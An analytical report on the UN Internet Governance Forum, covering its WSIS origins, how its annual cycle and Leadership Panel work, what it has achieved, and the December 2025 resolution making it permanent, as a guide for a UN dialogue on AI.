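# The permanent Internet Governance Forum as a precedent for UN dialogue on AI

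## How the Internet Governance Forum works

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy, together with the work that its participants do between meetings. It is multistakeholder, meaning that companies, civil society groups, engineers and academics take part alongside governments. Anyone may attend free of charge. The forum first met in Athens in 2006 and will next meet in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, with 359 sessions scheduled (IGF, 2026). Participants discuss policy but do not negotiate texts or take decisions, and governments take on no new obligations.

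In December 2025 the UN General Assembly made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, after two decades of temporary mandates. Four months earlier, the Assembly had created an annual dialogue on artificial intelligence, open to governments and others. The forum's twenty-year record is the obvious guide to what such a dialogue can do.

### The dispute behind the forum

The forum comes out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in two parts, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Governments at the summit disagreed over who should oversee the internet's central address system. ICANN, a private non-profit organisation in California, had managed domain names and other unique identifiers since 1998 under a contract with the US government. A number of governments wanted an intergovernmental body to take over the supervision, and Washington refused.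 (The American role ended only in 2016.)

Delegates in Geneva could not agree on what "internet governance" meant, so the Secretary-General set up a working group to study the question. The Tunis summit adopted a definition from the group's work, and the IGF's *About the Internet Governance Forum* still uses it. It defines internet governance as governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", developing and applying shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. The definition does not put any of these groups in charge. Each side could read its own view into "respective roles", which is probably why all of them could sign.

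The governments did not agree on oversight, but they did agree to create a forum for discussion. Paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda, the summit's closing text, asked the Secretary-General to convene the forum and gave it twelve tasks. Most of the tasks are modest. The forum is to discuss public policy issues, help bodies with overlapping responsibilities talk to one another, take up questions that no existing body covers, spread good practice, build expertise in developing countries and publish its proceedings. It may discuss "critical Internet resources", meaning the names and numbers whose oversight was in dispute. It is also to assess how far internet governance lives up to the summit's principles, and to identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations".

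That last task is the strongest power in the paragraph, and it is optional. The IGF WG-Strategy's *A Vision of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) Beyond 2025* (2024) recalls that the summit gave the forum no oversight powers and no part in the day-to-day running of the internet. The working group, made up of the forum's own planners, also concedes that the forum has never fully carried out some of its twelve tasks. The forum therefore differs from a decision-making body partly because of its mandate and partly because of how its organisers have used that mandate.

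The forum's first mandate ran for five years. The General Assembly renewed it for five more in 2010 and for ten in 2015, so the last temporary mandate ended in 2025.

### One cycle, from Riyadh to Lillestrøm

Planning for each meeting starts when the previous one closes. Planning for the twentieth meeting started in December 2024, after the forum had met in Riyadh.

The Secretary-General first appoints the Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), the forty people who plan the programme. They come from governments, companies, civil society and the technical and academic communities, across all five UN regional groups. They serve in a personal capacity, according to the IGF's call for nominations. In an ordinary year the Secretary-General replaces a third of them after a public call. For 2025 he picked all forty from former members and from the working group that had prepared the Tunis summit,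 so no newcomer had a seat in a year when the forum's future was in question. He did this because the timetable was short and he wanted to keep institutional memory while the General Assembly reviewed the summit's results, according to the IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026).

The next stage is consultation, which is open to everyone. The Advisory Group held two rounds in 2025, online in early February and in Geneva in mid-April. The group and its working groups also held more than twenty other meetings online. Responses to a public call for topics helped shape four headings. One covered trust and resilience online, another covered innovation that is responsible and sustainable, and the other two dealt with access and rights for everyone and with cooperation on digital policy. A suggestion can be dropped at this stage, but the headings are broad enough to exclude very little.

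Anyone may propose a workshop, but the Advisory Group selects which ones go ahead, and the 2025 programme had room for 52. Governments, treaty organisations and other global bodies can also hold "open forums", a separate category that filled 54 slots, slightly more than the entire workshop track. The 262 sessions also included 35 short talks, 34 events on the day before the official opening, nine main sessions on the year's priority issues and a high-level track that Norway, the host, ran with the UN.

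Funding limits the IGF's intersessional work, the projects that run between annual meetings. Policy networks bring experts together to map gaps in policy on a subject, and best practice forums collect experience of what has worked. Demand for new ones was high in 2025, but the budget covered only four. The Advisory Group agreed by consensus to continue four from the year before, on meaningful access, internet fragmentation, artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. For 2026, the IGF reported more than 60 proposals from the community and, again, four approved networks.

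Dynamic coalitions, a third kind of group, avoid this filter. They organise themselves around a subject and need only keep their membership, mailing lists and archives open. There were 32 of them in 2025, on topics from child rights to an interplanetary internet. But *Beyond permanence* (Cassa and Esterhuysen, 2026), a paper that grew out of an Advisory Group webinar, reports that one coalition's representative complained that few people know what the groups produce.

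The meeting took place in Lillestrøm, outside Oslo, from 23 to 27 June 2025. The secretariat counted over 9,000 participants, 3,435 of them in person and the rest online. Nearly 120 parliamentarians and parliamentary staff had their own track. Who attends depends heavily on where the forum meets, as the secretariat's figures for the last five meetings show.

| Meeting | Participants from the host's UN regional group | Governments | Civil society | Private sector |
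|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, Poland | 32% (Eastern Europe) | 19% | 35% | 25% |
| 2022, Ethiopia | 44% (Africa) | 29% | 32% | 16% |
| 2023, Japan | 57% (Asia-Pacific) | 16% | 24% | 37% |
| 2024, Saudi Arabia | 49% (Asia-Pacific) | 48% | 11% | 25% |
| 2025, Norway | 63% (Western Europe and Others) | 35% | 34% | 14% |

The forum is open to all, but its participants do not represent the world's internet users well, and the mix changes from year to year. Over 70% of participants in 2025 came from highly developed countries, even though the secretariat paid for 130 people from developing countries to travel to Norway. Between the 2024 meeting in Riyadh and the 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, civil society's share of participants tripled, while the private sector's fell by almost half.

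The forum's output is a set of "messages". Each session's organisers submit their main points and calls to action within hours of finishing. The secretariat condenses these into a draft, which in 2025 it published on the afternoon of the last day. Participants then had some time to suggest changes before the final Lillestrøm IGF Messages appeared. A point can be lost when the organisers write up their session, or when the secretariat condenses 262 sessions into a few pages under four headings. Nobody votes on the messages, and no delegation has to endorse them.

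Cassa and Esterhuysen, who both know the process from the inside, describe it as "an overnight selection of extracts" and judge it inadequate. They think a text assembled after the debate will stay weak however well it is edited, because the debate was never designed to produce it. That seems right, and it would apply to any large open meeting that tries to report a common view without negotiating one.

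Finally, the secretariat posts the messages on the forum's website with transcripts, session reports and, since 2025, AI-generated summaries. It also circulates a summary through the forum's networks and reports on progress to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, an intergovernmental body that follows up on the summit. None of the recipients is obliged to respond. In 2024, the planners' own strategy working group (IGF WG-Strategy) asked for better ways to get the messages to governments and to the bodies that write rules and standards, and suggested fixed points of contact with them. The four intersessional groups presented their 2025 results at an online launch on 2 December, more than five months after the annual meeting.

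### Staff, money and the national forums

A small secretariat at the UN Office in Geneva supports all this work. It reports to the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) in New York, which also manages the forum's money. The host government pays for the annual meeting under an agreement with UN DESA. Until the 2025 decision, a trust fund of voluntary donations paid for everything else: salaries, fellowships, support for the intersessional groups, and travel for Advisory Group members from developing countries. The donors are governments, companies, technical organisations and civil society groups, and a separate support association collects small donations. The UN classed the forum as an "extra-budgetary project", meaning that it was outside the organisation's regular budget.

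The IGF Leadership Panel's *Leadership Panel 2025 Report to the United Nations Secretary General* (2025) puts new private money for the fund in 2025 at a little over $500,000 and calls the panel's fundraising a "modest success". It recommends about $3 million a year for the secretariat, a small sum for a forum with thousands of participants, to come from both outside contributions and the UN's regular budget.

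The forum has also spread beyond its annual meeting. By February 2026 the secretariat recognised more than 178 independent national, regional and youth forums, which discuss internet policy for their own communities. The secretariat checks that they are open, non-commercial and multistakeholder, and helps them coordinate, but cannot tell them what to discuss. In 2025 it made grants to eleven of them, worth at most $5,000 for a national forum and $12,000 for a regional one. These forums have no formal vote on the global programme, but more than 100 of them jointly organised five sessions in Lillestrøm. Participants in the webinar that Cassa and Esterhuysen describe counted this network among the forum's greatest strengths, but complained that its parts had too few links between them.

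### The Leadership Panel

The Leadership Panel, the newest part of the forum's structure, is a response to an old complaint that the forum's discussions do not reach people with power. In 2019 a UN high-level panel on digital cooperation proposed three designs for global cooperation on digital policy. One was an "IGF Plus", which would add features such as a policy incubator and a help desk to the existing forum. In 2020 Secretary-General António Guterres issued a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which called for a more focused forum with more secure funding. Its paragraph 93(a) outlined a high-level multistakeholder body to give the forum strategic direction, which Guterres established as the Leadership Panel in 2022.

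The forum already had an appointed Advisory Group to steer it, and the Panel, a second group full of ministers and chief executives, could easily have bypassed it. The Advisory Group's members had some say in the Panel's design, and the IGF lists a set of ideas for putting paragraph 93(a) into practice among their strategy papers. To prevent the Advisory Group from being bypassed, the terms of reference make the two bodies distinct and leave the annual meeting and work programme with the Advisory Group. The Panel gives strategic advice, promotes the forum and its results, helps to attract senior participants and money, and passes messages between the forum and decision-making bodies.

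The Panel has ten members on two-year terms: two each from governments, the private sector, the technical community and civil society, and two prominent people at large. Five more serve because of their positions: the Advisory Group's chair, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and representatives of the past, present and next host countries. Members are unpaid, and donating does not entitle anyone to a seat. They meet under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This makes the Panel less open than the forum itself, which streams and transcribes its sessions, although the Panel does circulate a summary of each meeting.

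Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, chairs the Panel in the IGF's list of members, and Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, is vice-chair. The other eight are:

- Alkesh Kumar Sharma, a senior Indian official, and Karoline Edtstadler, an Austrian politician
- Hatem Dowidar, head of the Emirati telecoms group e&, and Maria Fernanda Garza of the International Chamber of Commerce
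- Lise Fuhr of the European research network GÉANT
- 'Gbenga Sesan of Paradigm Initiative, a Nigerian digital rights group
- Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University

The Panel's main product is *The Internet We Want*, a 2024 framework paper that describes a desirable internet as whole and open, universal and inclusive, free-flowing and trustworthy, safe and secure, and rights-respecting. Few governments would oppose these aims in public, and where the paper calls for others to "set goals", it mostly leaves them to decide what the goals should be. In two more specific papers from March 2025, the Panel set out its priorities for the General Assembly's review and its outlook for the forum, and requested permanent status and stable funding. The Panel also lists nine contributions to the talks on the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement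 on digital policy, and five to the review. Much of this work was persistent advocacy for the forum itself. The Assembly did make the forum permanent, but many others were asking for the same thing, and the Panel's own account cannot show how much influence it had.

There is little evidence that the Panel bypassed the Advisory Group. The two met together twice in 2023 and five times in 2025, and members of both sat on a sounding board that advised the diplomats in charge of the review. After the 2023 meeting, the Panel recommended limiting the programme to five themes, according to an IGF meeting summary. The 2025 programme had four, but the Advisory Group chose them and also decided which intersessional projects to keep.

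The Panel's plans for the forum drew a sharper objection. At the Panel's public session in Lillestrøm, recorded in Digital Watch's *IGF Leadership Panel Event* (2025), Cerf argued that the forum should have a more permanent role and more influence on policy. Bertrand de la Chapelle, who runs the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, replied from the audience that tying the forum more closely to normal UN procedure would destroy what makes it useful. He wanted to keep it as a "sandbox" in which the UN system can experiment.

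In its December 2025 report, the Leadership Panel asked the Secretary-General to continue the Panel, with staggered terms so that its members would not all leave at once. It is unclear whether he has done so. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Secretary-General Renews 2026 Internet Governance Forum Multistakeholder Advisory Group Membership* reports that he renewed the Advisory Group for 2026 and appointed a new chair, Jennifer Chung. But in July 2026 the IGF still listed the Leadership Panel's 2025 members, with host-country seats for Japan, Saudi Arabia and Norway and none for Kenya, the host of the coming meeting.

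## What the forum has and has not achieved

Most of the twelve tasks in the forum's mandate concern discussion. Anyone can check that discussion took place, but it is harder to establish whether it changed anything. A forum without powers can still bring people together, spread knowledge and skills, set agendas for other bodies and change their decisions. There is most evidence that this forum has done the first of these, and less evidence for each one after it.

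*Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum* (2025), by ICANN and the Internet Society, makes the strongest case for the forum. The Internet Society is a non-profit founded by Vint Cerf and other internet pioneers to support the network's growth. The study presents twelve examples, each describing a problem, what people did about it at the forum and where things stand now. It does not explain how the examples were chosen or consider what would have happened without the forum. It acknowledges that the forum's effects are "difficult to trace", because other organisations act on what participants learn or agree there.

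Neither author is neutral. The Tunis summit set up the forum instead of putting ICANN under intergovernmental supervision, so ICANN has an interest in its success. The Internet Society has helped fund the forum since it began, as it states in *Making the Most of the Internet Governance Forum* (2026). Several of the twelve successes are also programmes that one of the two organisations runs or funds. This doesn't make the facts wrong, but these are the best examples that two well-informed supporters could find, so a weak causal link in them suggests that the links in the rest of the record are weak too.

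People also disagree about what would count as success. The early assessment *Internet Governance Forum* notes that some participants see the forum merely as the product of a compromise over ICANN, while others see it as an experiment that will reshape diplomacy. Twenty years of peaceful meetings could count as success for the first group but would fall far short for the second.

### Bringing people together

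The forum has clearly brought governments and companies from around the world together. The 2025 meeting drew participants from more than 165 countries, according to the IGF Secretariat's *Report on the Implementation of the Outcomes of the World Summit* (2025). Over forty ministers, vice-ministers and digital ambassadors joined the high-level track, as did senior people from Google, Meta and TikTok. The United States and China were among the ten countries with the most people on site.

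The figures on who attends are less reliable than they look. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Participation and Programme Statistics* (2025) gives two sets of shares for the same meeting. The text puts governments at 35% and the private sector at 14%, which matches the secretariat's five-year comparison, but the chart labels give 27% and 19%. The page also reports that the government share fell by 21 points from the year before and the private sector's by 6, which fits the charts and not the text. If the charts are right, half of the participants came from the Western Europe and Others group, not 63% as the text has it, and the private sector's share fell by about a quarter after Riyadh, not by almost half.

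On either count, companies are a minority of participants, although they largely own and run the internet. The statistics do not show which companies attended or whether they sent anyone with authority over products.

Online access has increased attendance at the forum more than it has increased participants' control over the agenda. Most people who took part in the 2025 meeting did so remotely. But BTW Media's *Lillestrøm's remote majority and the persistence of agenda power* points out that the Advisory Group had already fixed the programme in April, when it picked about 51 workshops from 400 proposals. Some participants also complained after the meeting that moderators had delayed remote questions or given them low priority. These complaints came from individual submissions, so they do not show how common the problem was.

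The spread of national, regional and youth forums is better evidence that people value the format. There were 43 in 2015 and 177 by October 2025, and the IGF Secretariat estimates that they involve about 15,000 people a year in over 1,000 sessions. That is an average of about 85 people per forum, so many must be small. Still, the organisers set them up voluntarily, and the grants on offer are tiny.

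The Caribbean forum first met in 2005, a year before the global forum's first meeting in Athens, so the global forum does not deserve all the credit for the idea of regional forums. By 2009 the Caribbean participants had also written a regional policy framework, and the global forum has never produced anything comparable. The framework sets priorities, makes recommendations and names the groups that should carry them out, and participants have updated it regularly since.

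### Spreading knowledge and skills

A UN working group warned in 2005 that many people lacked the knowledge to take part in internet governance. More than 40 schools of internet governance have opened since 2007, and the forum's network includes over 50 youth initiatives. The IGF Secretariat reports that over 300 parliamentarians attended workshops and other training through the forum and its regional counterparts in 2025. These figures do not measure what participants did with what they learned.

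Internet exchange points in Africa are the best case for looking further, because their benefits are measurable. An exchange point is a facility where local networks connect directly. Without one, an email between two customers of rival providers in Nairobi might travel through Europe and back, and both providers would pay for the international link. ICANN and the Internet Society report that the number of exchange points in Africa rose from 19 to 46 in the ten years to 2020. A 2012 Internet Society study found that Kenya's exchange had cut the delay on local traffic from 200–600 milliseconds to 2–10 and saved local providers nearly $1.5 million a year, while Nigeria's had saved almost $1 million.

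The forum deserves credit for such savings only if engineers, providers or regulators learned something at a session, or met someone there who could help. They must then have persuaded competing companies at home to share a facility, found a neutral host for it and won over the regulator, and the networks must have connected and moved their traffic. The study documents the savings, a 2007 session in Rio de Janeiro on exchange points in less developed markets, and a 2016 presentation at the West African forum. It does not identify anyone who attended a session and then built an exchange.

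Judging by their dates, the two exchanges with the most impressive figures owe little or nothing to the forum for their existence. Kenya's opened in 2000, closed when the regulator intervened and reopened in 2002, four years before the forum first met. Nigeria's dates from around the time of the first meeting. The forum may still have helped them to grow or helped others to copy them.

Most of the other exchanges would probably have appeared without the forum. New undersea cables reached East Africa from 2009, traffic was growing fast, and the African Union ran its own programme to set up exchanges, with training from the Internet Society. Providers also had a direct financial reason to connect. The forum may have helped some projects start sooner by introducing engineers to sceptical officials, which is a useful and inexpensive service. Interviews with the founders of the newer exchanges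 could test this, as could a comparison between countries that sent regulators to the early sessions and similar countries that did not.

### Setting agendas

The forum's best claim to have shaped an agenda concerns ICANN. In Rio in 2007, participants discussed how to govern the internet's names and numbers, and a year later, in Hyderabad, they asked what should follow ICANN's agreement with the US government. The subject had a main session every year from 2009 to 2012. In 2016 the US government gave up its supervisory role over ICANN. Digital Watch's *Internet Governance Forum marks 20 years of reshaping global digital policy* reports that one participant in a 2025 session credited the forum with laying the groundwork for this change.

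That is plausible, because the forum gave ICANN's critics a regular public hearing after the summit had failed to settle the matter, and ICANN's defenders had to answer them. But there are other explanations. The US government announced in March 2014 that it intended to give up its special role, nine months after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had made that role harder to defend. ICANN's own community then worked out the terms. A participant's recollection is not enough to separate the effect of the forum's sessions from that of Snowden's disclosures.

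In other cases the forum took up a subject after others had begun the work. In 2014, nine network operators started Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security, a set of good practices to stop internet traffic from being misdirected. The initiative now has more than 1,000 participants. The earliest forum document about it that ICANN and the Internet Society cite is from 2019. The forum probably helped publicise the norms, but it did not put routing security on the operators' agenda.

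To influence another body's agenda, the forum also needs to give that body something it can use, and this was an early weakness. *Appraising the Success of the Internet Governance Forum* (Malcolm, 2008) judged the praise for the forum premature and found that the forum lacked the structure and procedures to make the recommendations its mandate allows. It proposed deliberation in small, moderated groups, both online and in person. Eighteen years later, Cassa and Esterhuysen's complaint about the forum's messages is much the same.

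Governments reached a milder version of this conclusion in 2012. The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development had set up a working group of 22 governments, with invited participants from business, civil society, the technical and academic community and international organisations. Its first two meetings, in 2011, ended without recommendations because the governments disagreed too much. The United Nations' *Report of the Working Group on Improvements to the Internet Governance Forum* (2012), agreed after three more meetings, recommends that the forum stay non-binding but produce more tangible and visible outputs. It also recommends that organisers set specific policy questions before each meeting and afterwards publish messages showing where opinions converge and diverge.

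The last recommendation is the most useful, because it would not require anyone to negotiate. A diplomat preparing for talks elsewhere could learn a lot from an accurate account of who disagrees about what. The forum now publishes messages, but the session organisers who supply their content have little reason to emphasise disagreement.

The working group also wanted more participants from developing countries, particularly the poorest, and more sessions on development to give them a reason to come. In its report on 2025, the IGF Secretariat still describes the group's recommendations as work in progress. Remote access has improved greatly since 2012, but people from highly developed countries still dominated the 2025 meeting.

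### Changing decisions made elsewhere

The clearest example of the forum influencing an outside decision concerns community networks, which residents build and run themselves where commercial providers offer no service. In 2016 one of the forum's dynamic coalitions adopted a declaration that defined these networks and recommended policies to support them. The coalition also produced a manual with a Brazilian university, the Internet Society and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. Brazil's telecoms regulator endorsed the manual as describing a model the country could adopt and scale up. In 2022 an ITU conference referred to "complementary access networks" in a resolution on digital divides.

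The forum's influence is much easier to trace here than in the case of exchange points, because a document links the forum to the regulator. But an endorsement falls short of a new rule, and the Internet Society was also promoting community networks through other channels, with over $3.1 million for 85 of them between 2020 and 2024. The success also came from a self-organised group that wrote and adopted a text, which the annual meeting does not do.

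DNSSEC is a standard that lets domain owners add digital signatures to their records so that attackers cannot send users to a false address. ICANN and the Internet Society describe years of forum sessions promoting such standards and report that 93% of top-level domains (endings such as .org) now have signatures. However, ICANN's contracts probably explain more of that figure than the forum's sessions do. The contracts have required signatures for every new generic domain since the 2012 round of applications, but ICANN cannot impose the same condition on country domains such as .ke. Only 66% of country domains have signatures, so nearly all other top-level domains must have them.

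The forum has made no visible difference to the dispute that led to its creation. The Tunis Agenda also called for "enhanced cooperation", a process to let governments set international public policy for the internet on an equal footing. Governments have never agreed on what this requires. Some, including India for a time, wanted a new UN body. The United States and most European governments replied that cooperation was already happening in existing organisations. The Commission on Science and Technology for Development set up two working groups on the question, but neither the first, which met from 2013 to 2014, nor the second, which met from 2016 to 2018, agreed on recommendations.

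The summit treated enhanced cooperation as a separate process, so it would be unfair to blame the forum for this. But if regular, open discussion gradually brought opponents closer together, one would expect some sign of it here after more than a decade.

NETmundial is a more direct test. After Snowden's disclosures, Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, and the head of ICANN wanted principles for internet governance that governments and others could adopt together. The forum had the right participants and was due to meet in September 2014, but Brazil hosted NETmundial as a separate meeting in São Paulo that April. Participants took two days to finish a draft that the organisers had prepared from written contributions, and adopted it as a non-binding statement by rough consensus. Russia and Cuba rejected the result, India withheld its support, and many civil society groups thought the language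 on surveillance was too weak.

A multistakeholder meeting can produce an agreed text quickly if its organisers design it to do so. When supporters of the forum wanted such a text, they went elsewhere to write it. They did so again in April 2024, when a second São Paulo meeting, NETmundial+10, adopted guidelines on running multistakeholder processes, even though the forum has extensive experience of running them.

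The forum still deserves some credit for NETmundial. Many of the people who made NETmundial work knew one another from the forum's meetings, and Brazil had hosted the forum in 2007. Without those relationships, six months of preparation might not have been enough. The 2014 NETmundial statement also called for a stronger forum with better outcomes, a longer mandate and stable funding, so the meeting was not intended to replace it.

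### The defence of a forum that does not negotiate

Defenders of the forum reply that critics are wrong to want negotiated texts from it. Delegates who negotiate a text arrive with instructions and avoid remarks that might weaken their position. Without a text, an official can admit doubt, and a company or an activist can challenge a minister directly. Opponents may also keep attending a meeting that cannot bind them. Bertrand de la Chapelle's defence of the forum in Lillestrøm as a "sandbox" rests on this reasoning.

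Some evidence suggests that the forum helps keep opponents talking. In December 2012 governments met in Dubai to revise an ITU treaty, but they split over the internet. Only 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the treaty did so, and the United States and most European countries refused. Both camps kept attending the forum, and three years later they agreed to renew it for a decade. ICANN and its critics also carried on their long public argument there without either side walking out.

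The forum has not always protected the free speech of those who attend. At the 2009 meeting in Egypt, UN staff removed a poster for a book on internet censorship because it mentioned China's "Great Firewall". The choice of host also matters. Civil society had a much smaller presence in Riyadh than in Lillestrøm. Cost and distance may explain part of that gap, but people who expect trouble for speaking openly also have good reason to stay away.

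If delegates do speak openly at the forum, it may also be because they expect nobody to act on what they hear. At NETmundial, governments, companies and activists accepted a negotiation and most of them endorsed the result, which suggests that open discussion and negotiation can be combined. A better test would compare what the same governments say on the same subjects at the forum and in ITU negotiations. The forum publishes its transcripts, so its side of the comparison would be easy to assemble.

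## How the forum became permanent, and what that changed

Governments had to decide at intervals whether to keep the forum. The Tunis Agenda asked the Secretary-General to consult participants within five years and advise member states on whether the forum should continue. The two renewals, in 2010 and 2015, each required a new General Assembly resolution, without which the mandate would have lapsed.

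The forum's expiry date gave governments something to bargain with. Resolution 70/125, which renewed the forum in 2015, also requested a second working group on enhanced cooperation, giving governments that wanted more control another chance to argue for it.

The effect on the forum's daily work is harder to establish. Donors have a reason not to promise money beyond a project's end date, and UN DESA cannot easily offer staff long contracts when donations may stop. In CircleID's *A Constitutional Moment for the IGF*, written during the 2025 review, Bertrand de la Chapelle describes a secretariat too short of people and money to do much beyond organising the annual meeting. He adds that the forum has to look for a host every year and has needed an emergency rescue three times. But he does not blame the expiry date for any of this, and a ten-year mandate left hosts plenty of time to volunteer.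 The date probably mattered most at the end of the mandate. When the Lillestrøm meeting closed in June 2025, the forum had no mandate to hold another, so planning for 2026 could not start in the usual way.

### The arguments over permanence

Supporters of permanence wanted the forum to stop devoting its effort to survival. They also hoped that a secure place in the UN would persuade more governments to take part, and that large technology companies would follow to meet the officials. The hope about companies is a guess that nobody has tested yet.

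De la Chapelle wanted the forum to continue but thought that extending its mandate, even permanently, was "totally insufficient". He asked the Assembly to order a full review in 2026, run by a group of governments and others, that would clarify the forum's mandate, write a charter for its many parts and settle how its work should feed into other bodies. He argued that donors would not pay more until the organisation's direction was clear. Permanence arguably also removes the only deadlines that made governments examine the forum's faults, although those deadlines had not achieved much, since the improvements agreed in 2012 were still unfinished in 2025.

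The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, circulated a paper in Lillestrøm that proposed ending the whole WSIS process and detaching the forum from the UN. The forum would then become a permanent institution outside government control, alongside ICANN and the regional registries that distribute internet addresses. The group argues that the internet community had already built working self-governance between 1996 and 2000, and that the summit began as an attempt by governments to regain control. It also credits private and social efforts with at least 90% of the digital development that WSIS calls for, but does not show how it reached that figure.

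The proposal's weak point is funding. ICANN gets its income from domain name fees and the registries get theirs from membership fees, but the forum has no service to charge for. Private donors had given little, even with the Leadership Panel's help. If the forum had become independent, its invitations would also no longer have come from the UN, and a UN invitation may be the main reason a ministry in a poor country sends anyone.

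### The negotiation

The UN ambassadors of Albania and Kenya co-facilitated the review. They published an outline in June 2025 and a first full draft at the end of August, which drew more than 100 written comments. They set up the Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board, made up of non-governmental members of the Advisory Group and the Leadership Panel, to bring outside views into the talks. The board summarised contributions, held office hours and published statements.

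The IGF Secretariat credits the board with making the review more transparent. CircleID's *WSIS+20*, a detailed account of the negotiation, is more critical. It reports that few governments joined the consultations with outside groups, and that the board's members could not enter the room, even as silent observers, while governments decided the future of the multistakeholder forum among themselves.

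None of them opposed permanence, but they disagreed about what should come with it, and the wording changed quickly in the last two weeks. The first revised draft, UN DESA's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), made the forum permanent in a single line. The second (UN DESA, 2025) added a secretariat and a reference to the UN budget. The third introduced a dialogue involving governments, and the fourth changed who would be talking to whom. Both of these later drafts are also on UN DESA's site.

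| Version | Status and secretariat | Role for governments | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rev1, 7 November | Permanent forum of the UN | Stronger engagement by governments and others from developing countries | Secretary-General to make proposals on future funding |
| Rev2, 3 December | Adds a UN DESA secretariat with "appropriate staffing and resources", under UN budget procedures | As in Rev1 | Proposal due during the Assembly's eightieth session, mixing core UN funds and voluntary contributions |
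| Rev3, 11 December | As in Rev2 | Adds a possible segment for dialogue between governments and other groups | As in Rev2 |
| Rev4, 13 December | As in Rev2 | Segment for dialogue among governments, open to all stakeholders | Proposal still due, but no mention of core funds or voluntary contributions |
| Final text, 17 December | As in Rev2 | Dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders" | As in Rev4 |

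Accounts differ on what the governments behind the dialogue originally wanted. According to CircleID, Russia and some governments from the Global South sought a governmental track inside the forum with a mandate to negotiate recommendations. The Internet Governance Project says that some members of the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, wanted a separate forum for governments only. These governments got very little from Rev3, since governments already talk to other groups at the forum, but two days later they had a dialogue among governments.

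The final edit dropped the word "segment", so the dialogue need not be confined to a slot at the annual meeting. But it also replaced "open to" other groups with "with the participation of" those groups, which makes it harder for governments to meet alone.

The text as a whole nearly failed. Line-by-line talks began on 9 December, and within two days governments had put most of the 127 paragraphs in brackets to mark them as disputed. The co-facilitators then circulated Rev3 under a "silence procedure", in which a text passes if nobody objects by a deadline. Governments objected to 55 paragraphs, and the United States said that it could not support the document. Rev4 also met opposition. The president of the General Assembly stepped in and worked out a final compromise overnight, in time for the opening of the high-level meeting on 16 December.

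In April, at the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, the United States had already voted against a resolution preparing the review, and it now hinted that it would call for a vote. Leading American technology organisations wrote to the State Department, asking it to keep supporting the forum. The US delegation stayed silent until the afternoon of 17 December, when it spoke last. It rejected the references to gender, climate and the UN's development goals, listed reservations on many other paragraphs and said that it would still support the multistakeholder approach. It did not ask for a vote. A vote would probably not have ended the forum, because a majority could have adopted the text anyway, but the forum would have become permanent over the objection of a country that had defended its model for twenty years.

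The Assembly adopted the document by consensus, though CircleID describes many governments as "equally unhappy" with it. The G77 and China complained that the financial commitments were weak and that governments gained no larger role in internet governance. They had insisted on a task force on financing digital development, but the EU, the United States and Britain opposed a new independent institution, and the two sides settled for an internal task force at the ITU. The EU accepted the result as better than a breakdown. Russia disliked the role given to the UN's human rights chief, and India found the whole text unambitious. Making the forum permanent was one of the few provisions that hardly anyone fought over, perhaps because the forum has no powers and so posed no threat to anyone.

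### What the resolution says about the forum

Paragraph 99 of resolution 80/173, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), makes the forum "a permanent forum of the United Nations", with a secretariat that UN DESA continues to host "on a stable and sustainable basis". The other seven paragraphs that deal directly with the forum contain only praise, requests and invitations.

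The forum will now continue unless governments agree to abolish it, whereas before the decision a deadlocked review could have ended it. Governments may criticise or reshape the forum at the next overall review of the summit's results in 2035, but it will not expire if they fail to finish a text. The December talks nearly collapsed, which shows why this protection is worth having.

Paragraph 99 does less for the forum's finances, promising "appropriate staffing and resources, in accordance with United Nations budgetary procedures" without naming a sum. Under those procedures, the Secretary-General proposes spending and member states approve it in the Assembly's budget committee. The resolution therefore means the forum can be considered for regular UN money but does not guarantee it any. Paragraph 103 invites the Secretary-General to propose a way of ensuring "sustainable funding".

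Most of the reporting duties fall on the forum. It must report every year to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development on how it is improving its methods and broadening participation (paragraph 98). It is also to send its results to relevant UN bodies, and paragraph 100 calls on them to take those results into account. Those bodies still have no duty to respond, but the forum's staff can now cite a resolution when they ask another UN office to read the results.

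Under paragraph 101, the forum is to work on "establishing and facilitating" the dialogue among governments as a way of improving the forum's methods and bringing in more participants from developing countries. The paragraph does not mention recommendations or negotiated texts. Paragraph 102 calls for stronger work between meetings and more support for national and regional forums, which will cost money that the resolution does not provide.

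The forum's powers did not change, and it still cannot take decisions. Paragraph 96 of the resolution calls it the "primary" multistakeholder platform for discussing internet governance, a phrase from the 2024 Global Digital Compact, but ties that role to the forum's original mandate in paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda. The resolution also repeats the call for enhanced cooperation, so the old argument over the role of governments remains open.

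### Has the UN absorbed the forum?

The Internet Governance Project thinks the UN has absorbed the forum into its bureaucracy as an official function. It leaves open whether the forum will spread multistakeholder habits through the UN or the UN will make internet governance more intergovernmental. But it calls the dialogue among governments "not a bad idea, if it works as intended", because governments would have to discuss their positions with everyone else at the forum.

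Absorption is too strong a word for what happened in December 2025, because the forum had never been independent in the way the group wanted. The Secretary-General already convened the forum and appointed its planners, UN DESA managed its money, and UN staff controlled its venues, as the removal of the censorship poster in 2009 showed.

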